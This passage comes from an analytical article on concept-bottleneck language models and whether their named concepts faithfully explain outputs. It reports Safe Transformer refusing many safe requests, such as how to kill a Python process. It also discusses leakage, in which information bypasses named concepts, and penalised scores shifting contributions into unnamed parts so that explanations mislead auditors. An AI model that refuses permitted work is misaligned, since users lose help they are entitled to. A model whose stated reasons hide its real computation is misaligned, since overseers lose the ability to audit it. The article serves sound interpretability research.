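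Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about changing inputs are legitimate. The two sides also agree that concept lists are usually incomplete and that strict models lose accuracy. They disagree about what the concepts are for. A radiologist who adds what she knows to a model's prediction mainly needs her corrections to improve it, and a well-trained leaky model may serve her better than a strict one. An auditor has to approve a rule in advance, so the named concepts must be the whole reason for the model's decisions. When a strict screener wrongly turns the licence holder away, the auditor can see why. A leaky screener may answer him correctly, but the auditor can't tell from the concepts who else it would answer.

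## What happened to the concept layer when language models were trained through one?

A strict bottleneck is hardly possible for a language model that writes text. At every step the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a list of topics can't determine whether the next one should be "the" or "a". Any concept list is so far from complete for this task that both main attempts so far give the model a path to the output that doesn't go through the named concepts.

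*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) began with text classification, which needed no such path. Its classifier of film reviews was 94.1% accurate, against 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Part of this accuracy came from the way the concept labels were made. ChatGPT wrote a list of concepts for each class, and a smaller language model scored how well each concept fit each text. A correction step then set a score to zero unless its concept was on the list for the text's correct class, so a positive restaurant review that calls the food overpriced gets a zero for "overpriced". Without this correction, accuracy on film reviews was 90.1%. No gradient from the class label reached the encoder, but the concept labels already contained information about the class, much as De Santis and colleagues found for VLG-CBM.

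### Clearing concepts out of the unnamed layer

For text generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama3-8B, an open-weight language model. They placed the concept scores next to a layer of unnamed scores, and a linear output layer predicted the next token from both. The model trained on news had only four named concepts: world, sport, business and technology. This design risks letting the unnamed layer learn the topic too, so that the output layer doesn't need the named scores.

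They dealt with this through adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while training the unnamed layer to make the classifier give every concept the same probability, which for news is 25% per topic. They discarded the classifier after training.

To test steering, they set one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. The chance levels in the table assume that all classes are equally common.

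| Training text | Chance | Steering success, no removal | Steering success, with removal | Concept accuracy, no removal | Concept accuracy, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Removal made steering much more reliable but barely changed concept accuracy, so we can't tell from concept accuracy whether the output layer uses the concepts. Sun and colleagues describe steering without removal as close to random. That is fair for film reviews, but on news, steering without removal succeeded twice as often as chance. On film reviews, removal also raised perplexity (how hard the text is for another language model to predict) from 59 to 116.

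A linear classifier can miss information that the output layer can still use. Suppose that two unnamed scores, a and b, are each 1 or −1, and that the topic is sport when they are equal and business when they differ. No linear classifier can predict the topic from a and b. Suppose also that the output layer gives the words "goal", "match", "profit" and "shares" totals of a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a, respectively. The highest total always belongs to a word from the right topic, so the model writes about sport or business without using the named scores.

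The removal also doesn't affect any extra information inside the named scores, which are trained on both the token loss and the concept loss. If the concept loss takes its usual form for a choice among classes, it depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding 1 to all four news scores would not change that loss, and the output layer could use the shift as a signal about any word.

Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four named scores. Two mark a request as benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. The model recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and setting a reply score by hand produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. Because the two pairs are separate, accurate detection doesn't show that the reply depends on the request scores.

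### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs went from a handful of concepts to tens of thousands and trained its models through the concept layer from the start. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design in which the model rebuilt its internal state as a sum of named and unnamed concepts and passed only that sum to the output layer. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues describe, adds a residual to the sum.

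For each token position, the network produces an internal state h of 4,096 numbers. One head turns h into 33,732 named scores between 0 and 1, and another turns it into 101,196 unnamed scores. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each score by its embedding and adding up the results gives the named part k and the unnamed part u, and the residual r is whatever remains:

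k = Σ sᵢ × Kᵢ

u = Σ tⱼ × Uⱼ

r = h − k − u

Here sᵢ and tⱼ are the named and unnamed scores, and Kᵢ and Uⱼ are their embeddings. The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token y splits exactly:

logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token.

Suppose a chatbot built this way is about to answer the pistol question with the word "Sorry". The concept *names a weapon* has a score of 0.9, and its embedding adds 2.0 to the logit of "Sorry" at full strength. The concept *is fiction* has a score of 0.1, and its embedding subtracts 1.5 at full strength. The named part therefore contributes 1.8 − 0.15 = 1.65. If the unnamed part contributes 3.0 and the residual 0.6, the logit is 1.65 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 5.25.

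Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because leaving it out of a version with 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 0.36 to 0.31. The full model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48% and 67%.

### Four losses and where their gradients go

An automatic system cut the training text into 11 billion chunks of about 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code), and an annotator model labeled each chunk with concepts. Another language model rated a sample of these labels from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The average rating was 2.94.

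Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so training hides a random share of the tokens and the model fills them in. Its total loss adds four losses with equal weight:

| Loss | What lowers it | What its gradient changes |
|---|---|---|
| Word loss | Predicting the hidden tokens | The network, the output layer, and the named scores and embeddings |
| Concept loss | Named scores that match the chunk's labels | The network and the named scores |
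| Reconstruction loss | An unnamed part equal to h minus the true named part | The unnamed head only |
| Independence loss | Low covariance between the named and unnamed parts | The unnamed head only |

The losses that separate named from unnamed concepts therefore never correct a named concept's score. Only the concept loss trains that score to match the concept's name, and it does so loosely in two ways.

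Its labels apply to whole chunks, so the model combines the token scores s₁ to s_T for a concept into a probability that the concept occurs somewhere:

chunk probability = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

If a chunk contains the concept and one hidden token has a score of 0.99, the concept loss is at most 0.010 nats, whatever the other tokens' scores are. Those other scores can therefore encode which word belongs in each position. The scores have much less freedom when the concept is absent, because 75 hidden tokens with scores of just 0.01 each would already bring the chunk probability to 53%.

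The concept loss is also averaged over all 33,732 concepts. The joint training formula adds λ times the sum of the concept losses, so a weight of 1 on the average is equivalent to a λ of about 0.00003, compared with 0.01 in Koh and colleagues' bird models. If distorting a concept's score improved word prediction by 0.0001 nats per token across a chunk, the total loss would fall even if that concept's own loss rose by up to 3.4 nats. With such a small weight, other measures are needed to keep the word loss from affecting the named scores.

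### Keeping the word loss away from the named scores

Madsen and colleagues sometimes compute the output from the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores, which is called teacher forcing. On these steps, the named part consists of labels, so the word loss has no predicted score to act on, as in independent training. Pretraining began with true labels on every step and lowered the share to half by the midpoint. The developers didn't use true labels throughout because the output layer would never have learned to work with predictions, which are all it has when the model is in use.

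They tested this choice on the smaller model. When the share of true labels stayed at half, the named embeddings matched their names fairly well, with a rating of about 3.7 out of 5. When it fell to zero, the rating stalled near 2.6, while accuracy on the language tasks did not change. True labels probably help because they switch an embedding on only in text about the concept, so the word loss trains it toward the words in such text. Predicted scores also switch it on in other text, especially early in training.

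The residual also offers some protection, because recomputing it cancels any change to a named score. If gradients pass through both the residual and the named part, they cancel too, so the word loss does not directly change the score.

Residual dropout partly undoes this protection. During training it sets random parts of the residual to zero, so that the output can't rely on them. Wherever a part is missing, a named score can change the output again, so the word loss can push information into that score. Madsen and colleagues also stop the word loss's gradient at the unnamed head, so the unnamed scores can't adapt to take up the missing information. Raising the dropout rate probably moves more of the prediction into the concept layer, but also increases the pressure on the named scores. The developers raised the rate from 0.1 in pretraining to 0.3 afterwards.

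The residual can also compensate for mistakes in the named scores. Madsen and colleagues write that it vanishes when the unnamed part matches its target, but that holds only if the named scores are right. The target is h minus the true named part, so a perfect match leaves

r = true named part − predicted named part

Suppose the text names a weapon but the score is only 0.1. The residual would then contain the other 0.9 of the embedding, which adds 1.8 to the logit of "Sorry". A reader would see a contribution of 0.2 from *names a weapon*, although the total effect on the logit is 2.0. In practice the unnamed head has to predict its target from h, so it will only approximate this case.

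### Entanglement late in pretraining

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens. For the first two thirds, the independence loss stayed low, meaning the named and unnamed parts had little covariance. In the final third, the loss rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Over the whole run, the two concept heads' combined share of the output grew from 0.62 to 0.85.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the entanglement to two schedules that reached difficult settings at about the same time. Training was hiding more than half of the tokens, and the output layer was relying increasingly on predicted concepts. Their evidence is the timing, and no experiment separated the two causes. The share of true named labels had already reached its lowest point by the midpoint, well before entanglement rose, so that change alone can't explain the rise. The substitution for the unnamed part was still falling, which fits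 the timing better.

Results from smaller models had not suggested a problem. Ismail and colleagues had worried that larger networks would have "more capacity to route around bottlenecks", but found that named and unnamed parts became more independent as models grew. Madsen and colleagues found the same trend and used it to predict the full model's independence loss. They emphasise that a fit based on computation alone predicted 2.16, while the loss after the next stage of training was a better 1.55. But a second fit, which treated model size and amount of data separately and matched the small models more closely, had predicted 0.62, and the actual loss was two and a half times that.

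Steering was also unreliable at the end of pretraining. The developers added a concept's embedding to the internal state in several layers of the network, which tests the embedding, not an edit to the concept score. For about a third of the concepts, the score stayed near zero however strongly they added the embedding. When steering worked, it lowered the quality of the text. On scales from 0 to 2, steered text averaged 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 when the prompt described the concept instead.

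The next stage, mid-training, used another 150 billion tokens to fix these problems. It hid tokens at a uniformly random rate, gradually withdrew the true labels, and let at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. A second independence term penalised covariance between the named part and the residual. Four short phases also trained the model to raise a concept's score when its embedding was added, and to write words associated with the concept. Steered text improved to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. As with concept embedding models, a model trained on interventions tends to respond to them, so the improvement is weak evidence that the concept scores mean what their names suggest.

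### Before and after instruction tuning

Madsen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. They kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses on at their previous weights, but used no true labels at all. Every step was therefore joint training, apart from the shelter that the residual gave. They measured the concept layer after each stage:

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
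|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment with names, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that tuning maintained the model's interpretability. They describe the independence loss as decreasing, but their table shows it rising by 85%, to above its pretraining peak. A rise fits their interpretation that the named and unnamed concepts overlap more. They suggest that the concepts in a chatbot's reply differ more from those in the user's message than the concepts in neighbouring passages of ordinary text differ from each other, which makes the reply's concepts harder to predict. They did not test this explanation.

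The overlap can make a concept harder to suppress. If the unnamed part also varies with *names a weapon*, setting the named score to zero leaves some of that information in the unnamed part. The rise in overlap could instead mean that the named scores have picked up information that used to be only in the unnamed part. Covariance is symmetric, so the measure can't distinguish between these cases.

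Some of the rise may not be overlap at all. The loss is

independence loss = (sum of squared entries of ΨᵀΦ) / (d² × (M − 1))

where Φ and Ψ hold the named and unnamed parts at M hidden tokens, after subtraction of their averages, and d is 4,096. Nothing in the formula corrects for the size of the two parts. If both grew by about 17%, the loss would rise by 85% with no change in correlation. The formula also divides by M − 1 only once, although a squared covariance would require dividing twice, so the same correlation gives a higher value when there are more hidden tokens. A correlation coefficient would avoid both problems. Until someone reports one, the rise is a warning sign more than a measurement of how much the layer deteriorated.

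### How much of the output has a name?

Concept contribution compares the sizes of the three parts of a logit:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |r·W_y|)

For "Sorry" in the earlier example, the measure is 4.65 / 5.25 = 0.89, which happens to be close to the tuned model's average. The named concepts account for only 1.65 / 5.25 = 0.31. If they contributed 0.05 and the unnamed concepts 4.6, the measure would still be 0.89. Absolute values can also hide cancellation. A named contribution of 5 and an unnamed one of −5 count as 10 units of explained output, although they sum to zero.

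The best clue to the split between named and unnamed concepts comes from a test in which the developers compressed the unnamed embeddings to save memory. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the alignment of the named concepts stayed the same. The unnamed head therefore probably supplied at least a tenth of the output before the change, and its share could be much larger. A handful of topic labels contain little information about grammar or word order, so most of the information for choosing individual words has to come from the unnamed part, the residual, or leakage in the named scores. Checking the coverage condition for semantic faithfulness requires measuring the named share separately, because the combined measure could rise from 0.876 to 0.893 while the named share fell.

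One possible remedy is to name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by listing the tokens that each embedding makes most likely. The company found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score from 0 to 1, most of the discovered concepts fell between 0.20 and 0.30 and most of the original ones between 0.35 and 0.45, but a language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

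These names describe how a concept affects the output, not what in the input activates it. An embedding that promotes "Sorry" and "unfortunately" might get the name *apology*, even if its score rises for every request that mentions a firearms licence.

### What a concept loss of 0.002 can show

The concept loss looks tiny because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk. On 597,000 held-out chunks, the annotator assigned 4.93 million labels, or about 8.3 per chunk. A randomly chosen concept is therefore present with a probability of p = 8.3 / 33,732, or about 0.00025. Consider a guesser that never reads the text and gives every concept this probability. Its average loss is

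−p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.0023

which is hardly worse than Steerling-8B's 0.002. A guesser that knew how common each individual concept is would do slightly better. By contrast, a detector that gave each labelled concept a probability of 50% and every other concept zero would score about 0.0002.

This doesn't prove that Steerling-8B detects concepts badly. The held-out chunks came from a sample with extra examples of rare concepts, and the text used to measure the loss may have a different number of labels. The annotator also misses some concepts, and the loss penalizes the model for detecting them. Each time the model assigns 99% probability to a concept that the annotator missed, the average rises by 0.00014, so a dozen such cases in a chunk would add 0.0016. But guessing could nearly match the reported loss, so it isn't evidence of good detection either, and three decimal places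 are too few to show whether tuning changed anything. Madsen and colleagues count it as a success that their small models predicted the loss to within 0.0004, a fifth of its value.

The alignment rating has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't take the input into account. A language model rates how well a concept's name, its description and the tokens that its embedding promotes most fit together. If tuning made the *is fiction* score rise for licence holders as well as for stories, the concept's embedding could still promote words such as "novel" and "character", and the rating would stay the same. Madsen and colleagues also asked people to judge the concept names, and the judges on average rated the automatic names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). The judges compared the names with words typical of the labelled text, so their ratings apply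 to the concept library and not to the trained model's scores.

The steady alignment is still mildly reassuring. In these runs, once the embeddings had learned to promote the right words, joint training didn't undo it. Withdrawing the true labels early in training left the smaller model's rating near 2.6. In the full model, withdrawing them only in mid-training did no visible harm, and the rating stayed near 3.8 through instruction tuning.

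None of the four measures detects leakage inside the named scores. Parisini and colleagues' measure would compare how much information a named score and its label each contain about the hidden words, both before and after tuning. This would take a very large amount of computation for all 33,732 concepts, but should be feasible for a few dozen that matter for safety. A test requiring less computation would replace the predicted scores with the true labels in the tuned model, hold the other two parts fixed, and check whether word prediction gets worse. If it did, the output layer would probably be using information in the predicted scores that the labels lack.

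### Instruction data and refusals

The instruction data was Dolci Instruct SFT, a collection made for the open model OLMo 3. Madsen and colleagues do not say whether it contains refusals or other safety examples, and their measures don't separate such examples from the rest. Training stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, so the results don't show how the layer responds to reinforcement learning. They suggest rewards based on concepts as a next step.

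Few labels in the concept list are specific to safety. Of the 33,732 labels, 33,606 describe content, about 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and 8 are relevant to alignment. Some content labels surely cover weapons or poisons, but a refusal policy also depends on exceptions and intentions, which topic labels rarely capture.

During instruction tuning, the concept loss applied only to the chatbot's final reply, not the user's request. The annotator labels what a passage is about, so it would label "Sorry, I can't help with that" as something like *apology*, whatever in the request led to the refusal. Even if the concept scores matched these labels perfectly and the contributions added up exactly, an auditor might still not know why the chatbot refused.

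## What has been shown when safety itself was trained through a named layer?

A named variable for the decision to refuse can make refusals easier to trace. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) added one to a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by inserting a *safety bit* halfway through its layers. The bit is 1 if the request is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. This single bit both records the judgement and controls the reply, whereas Sun and colleagues' chatbot had separate scores for the request and the reply.

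### Training a safety bit

In the first stage of training, Feng and colleagues froze the chatbot and trained an encoder to set the bit based on the request. They used 18,000 safe prompts from a general instruction dataset and 18,000 unsafe ones from a safety dataset.

The second stage, contrastive training, trained the chatbot to help or refuse according to the bit. The encoder and the lower half of the chatbot were frozen, and each of 9,000 ordinary prompts was paired with two replies. The chatbot learned to give the helpful reply when the bit was 1 and one of twelve stock refusals, such as "I must decline this request," when it was 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, only the bit indicated which reply to give.

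This amounts to independent training with a hard score. The experiment therefore lacks the pressure that causes leakage, and it can't show how faithful a named score would remain under that pressure.

The inserted layer also has unnamed bits at every token. The paper's tests suggest that these bits mostly affect wording, although the paper describes them as carrying the content of the reply. The model draws them at random when it writes, so they can't carry information about a particular request. With the safety bit fixed at 1, ten random draws gave nine different answers to a request for health tips but only one answer to a question about the capital of France. The content of the request reaches the upper half through the internal state of the lower layers, which enters together with the bits and is a side channel wide enough for the whole request.

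### What the bit controls

XSTest is a benchmark with 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues first set the bit by hand, then let the encoder choose it:

| Model | Safe requests answered | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 (safe) | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 (unsafe) | 0% | 100% |
| Bit chosen by the encoder | 32.8% | 99.5% |

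Setting the bit to 0 always produced a refusal, which is strong evidence that the bit controls behaviour. Setting it to 1 roughly restored the original chatbot, which still refused 39% of the unsafe requests. The bit can't account for those refusals, which probably come from the chatbot's earlier safety training, still acting through the side channel.

The paper's headline result is an attack success rate of 0 to 0.7%, meaning the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer. This range holds for two of the three question sets:

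| Question set | Original chatbot | Fine-tuned chatbot | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 17.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| CatQA | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| AdversarialQA | 27.3% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Average | 24.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% |

Each figure averages over four prompt formats. With one format on AdversarialQA, Safe Transformer's rate was about 20%, compared with 6% for the fine-tuned chatbot. Safe Transformer also had an advantage in the comparison, because its encoder was trained on 18,000 unsafe prompts, while the fine-tuned chatbot was trained only on helpful replies.

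A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. On XSTest, Safe Transformer refused 168 of the 250 safe requests and 199 of the 200 unsafe ones, so 46% of its refusals were mistakes. XSTest is meant to provoke such mistakes, and the share would be lower in ordinary use. A fairer comparison would be with the original chatbot plus a separate classifier that sends a stock refusal to any request it judges unsafe. That might do equally well without weakening the chatbot's other abilities. Safe Transformer's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 36% to 24%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of mathematics in its training data.

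### Is a faithful switch a faithful reason?

Safe Transformer refused some safe requests, including "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. The bit was 0, so a reader would conclude that the chatbot refused because the request was unsafe. The bit did cause the refusal, but it mislabeled a safe request as unsafe.

The encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out data, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, and the encoder could use anything that differed between the datasets, including alarming words. The screener that learned to recognise weapons by a blunt tone had the same kind of flaw. Feng and colleagues also blame the narrow range of their training data.

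Contrastive training gives the bit a second meaning, "refuse". All the prompts in this training came from the general instruction dataset, so the upper layers learned to refuse whenever the bit was 0, even if the request was harmless. Naming the bit "refuse" would be accurate, but then the explanation for a refusal would only be that the bit was set to refuse.

Even if a judgement of "unsafe" were correct, a licence holder couldn't learn from it why the chatbot refused his request. With the screener's three scores, an auditor could at least see whether the decision depended on the weapon, the request for instructions or the absence of a story. The safety bit corresponds to the screener's output rather than its concepts, and an ordinary network computes it. The bit is useful for overriding a decision, but it doesn't contain a rule that an auditor could approve.

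### Named scores in a reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that scores replies and has learned from people's choices between pairs of them. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put the named layer there. Their reward is a weighted sum of ten concept scores, including helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity and safety:

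reward = w₁(x) × c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) × c₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. The logistic function turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first reply.

Suppose a refusal to answer the pistol question scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a set of instructions scores 0.1 and 0.9. With weights of 2 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.1, and the model prefers the refusal with 71% probability. If the weight on safety is 0.5, the rewards are 0.65 and 0.95, and the probability falls to 43%. A separate network chooses these weights for each prompt. An auditor can see the weights for any prompt already tried, but can't see a general rule for how much safety counts.

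GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two replies was better on each concept. To reduce the labelling cost, Laguna and colleagues acquired only 320 labels per round, where one label covers one concept for one pair of replies. They chose the labels by expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The averages are over plausible versions of the model. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, probably by mistake. If one version gives a 90% chance that the first reply is safer and another gives 10%, the average is 50% and the gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain. The method therefore favours labels that would reduce disagreement between versions.

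Concept accuracy rose faster with this method than with random selection, while preference accuracy was about the same. The paper plots both accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. GPT-4o had already labelled all the data, so the experiment simulated the reduction in labelling.

Laguna and colleagues did not measure leakage, although two of them had helped develop Makonnen and colleagues' measure of it. They trained the concept scores and the preferences jointly, used soft scores and had few concept labels, all of which are usual causes of leakage. Preference accuracy also did not improve when concept accuracy did. This could be because the scores already carried extra information about preferences, or because the concepts that improved mattered little.

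This setup ruled out one common cause of leakage, though, which is an incomplete concept list. The researchers computed the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, so the list covered everything the preferences depended on. Real human preferences depend on things that no list of ten concepts covers, so leakage would do more to improve the predictions of a reward model trained on them.

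The paper's warning about leakage mostly concerns exposure to the dataset during pretraining. Llama-3-8B had probably seen the dataset, and its internal states already correlated strongly with the concepts, so that extra labels hardly helped when those states were used. This contaminates the experiment, but it doesn't show that a score contains information beyond the concept it is named for.

An earlier reward model, ArmoRM, also combined named objectives with weights that depended on the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for examining reward models, compares the direction that raises the reward with directions for six concepts, such as hedging and agreement. The highest cosine similarity was 0.08 for ArmoRM and 0.34 for Skywork, a reward model without named objectives. This suggests that named objectives don't by themselves tie the reward to familiar concepts, though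 the comparison doesn't test for leakage.

Even a faithful reward model would only show why a reply received its reward. The chatbot trained on those rewards is a separate network and may not have a concept layer.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The clearest case of a named layer exposing a bad reason is older and comes from a video game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Atari games through a concept layer. The concepts were properties of objects, such as position, and relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learned by trial and error to choose actions from the concepts, and the researchers then converted it into a decision tree that people could read.

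In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then noticed that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers, which probably made the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

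To check this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary agents without a concept layer failed just as badly, even though maps of the pixels that mattered to them had looked reasonable, highlighting the ball and both paddles. To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects. Agents trained with the shorter list played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

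The layer could expose this mistake because the meaning of its concepts was fixed. The experimenters took object positions from the game's memory and computed relations with fixed formulas, so the reward for winning could change how the agent used a concept but not what the concept measured. With joint training, an encoder could have computed its *ball height* score from the opponent's paddle. Because the paddle's height and the ball's had a correlation of 0.99, the score would still have accounted for about 98% of the variation in the ball's height. The tree would then have appeared to follow the ball, and removing the opponent from the list would have had no effect.

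A chatbot's designers can't copy this arrangement directly, because no memory address holds the true value of *is fiction*. They would have to train an encoder for it, then freeze the encoder before safety training could change it. An imperfect encoder may still work. When Delfosse and colleagues made the detector miss 5% of objects and added small errors to the positions, agents with a neural network in place of the tree learned about as well as they did without those errors in every game but one.

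### Suppressing concepts without retraining

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes changing a model's concepts while it is in use, without changing its weights. The company either suppresses concepts that are active in a harmful reply or copies the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto a harmful prompt. In the company's own tests on prompts from the WildGuard safety dataset, these methods cut the share of harmful replies from the base version of Steerling-8B from 80% to 29%.

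Guide Labs reports that this method beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but it fine-tuned a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. The post also doesn't include how often the model refuses harmless requests. Copying the pattern of a refusal is a switch much like the safety bit, and someone still has to decide which prompts need it.

Suppression works more like a filter on words than like an edit to a concept score. As Madsen and colleagues describe it in their later report on Steerling-8B, the developers push the network's internal state away from the concept's embedding in several layers. They also lower the logit of each word v that the embedding promotes:

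new logit of v = old logit of v − s × max(0, e·W_v)

Here s is the strength, e is the embedding scaled to length 1, and W_v is the output layer's weights for the word. Suppose s is 2 and the scaled embedding of *names a weapon* has a dot product of 1.5 with the weights for "pistol" and −0.5 with those for "Sorry". The logit of "pistol" falls by 3, and the logit of "Sorry" stays the same. Without the maximum, the logit of "Sorry" would rise by 1. In the developers' example, plain subtraction of a concept about publishing made the model favour unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

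The formula doesn't contain the concept's score, so it can suppress a word even if the information that led to the word came through the unnamed part or the residual. That makes the method more robust, but its success is weak evidence about whether the score is faithful.

The weights don't change, so no safety gradient can distort the scores, but any leakage or overlap from earlier training remains. Such leakage or overlap could explain part of the 29%, as could a poor choice of concepts.

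An outside test found no benefit from editing scores. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to spot medical emergencies in patient descriptions. On 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor, the model recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case they set the scores of the 20 concepts most related to the hazard to fixed values. They also tried random concepts:

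| Scores set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Basu and colleagues suggest that the concept layer contributes very little and that the information bypasses it, noting that 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. But that still leaves about 27 active concepts out of 33,732, which is reasonable for a layer of topic labels.

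The losses may have little to do with the edits. The model recognised 36% of these hazards at first. If it had answered every case again at random, with the same 36% chance of recognising the hazard, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections, close to the result for random concepts. The researchers sampled the original answers with a lot of randomness and mention switching it off only for two of the other methods they tested, so chance probably explains much of the change. Over the full set of 400 cases, the model flagged 35% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones, so it could barely tell the two apart before the edits. Although the test is good evidence that these edits didn't help with triage, it is weak evidence about where the information flows.

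### Before and after safety fine-tuning

No published study appears to have measured leakage in a concept bottleneck model before and after safety fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from the instruction tuning of Steerling-8B, but the measures used there can't detect leakage inside the named scores.

This tuning probably included some safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, started from the same version of the instruction data. It had to remove examples derived from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, along with replies that opened with a refusal. Madsen and colleagues describe no such filtering, so their model presumably learned to refuse through its concept layer.

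*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) compares Steerling-8B's concept contributions before and after a change in behaviour, but the change came from examples in the prompt, not from training. When the prompt included examples of step-by-step instructions on non-medical subjects, the model's answers to medical questions contained about 0.5 more signs of overconfidence on average. The same comparison would work after fine-tuning, but it would show only which named concepts contributed more. A concept could contribute more because the model relies on it more or because its score now encodes something else.

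Researchers could use the filtered data for a more direct experiment. They could tune two copies of Steerling-8B from the same starting point for the same number of steps, one on the full collection and one without the safety examples and refusals, then compare task leakage for concepts such as weapons and fiction. The test requests should include many exceptions like the licence holder's.

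## What happens when the concept scores themselves are rewarded or penalised?

A concept loss compares a concept score with a label, so it pushes the score up when the concept is present and down when it is absent. A penalty on the score pushes it down whether or not the concept is present, and a reward for a high score likewise pushes it up in both cases. An inaccurate score raises the concept loss, but under a penalty or reward it can directly lower the training loss.

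### When a penalty overrules a label

A trainer might use both signals at once. Suppose the chatbot's draft reply names a weapon, so the label is 1, and the trainer adds a penalty of μ times the score s to the usual concept loss. Leaving out the task loss, the part of the total that depends on this score is

loss = −λ × ln s + μ × s

The slope of this loss is μ − λ/s, which is zero at s = λ/μ. If μ is no larger than λ, the loss is lowest at s = 1 and the score stays correct. If μ is twice λ, the score settles at 0.5, and if μ is ten times λ, it settles at 0.1. For a draft that doesn't name a weapon, the label and the penalty both push the score to 0. Accuracy on harmless drafts therefore stays perfect, and an average over mostly harmless text would hardly show the problem.

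A small penalty can outweigh a weak concept loss. In Steerling-8B, the concept loss has a weight λ of about 0.00003 per concept. Penalising one concept's probability with a weight μ of only 0.001 would move that probability to about 0.03 in text where the concept is present, even if training still used the concept labels.

A penalty on concept scores is meant to change what the model writes. It can do so in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the text, so the penalty can fall only if the model gives the same text different concept scores.

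### Moving the contribution elsewhere

A small calculation shows how an output can stay the same while its explanation changes. It is an illustration, not a model of any real network. Suppose an output needs a total contribution of 1 from a named concept, k, and an unnamed feature, u. Training prefers small contributions and penalises the named one, so it minimises

(k² + u²)/2 + μk, subject to k + u = 1

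Replacing u with 1 − k and setting the slope to zero gives 2k − 1 + μ = 0, so

k = (1 − μ)/2 and u = (1 + μ)/2

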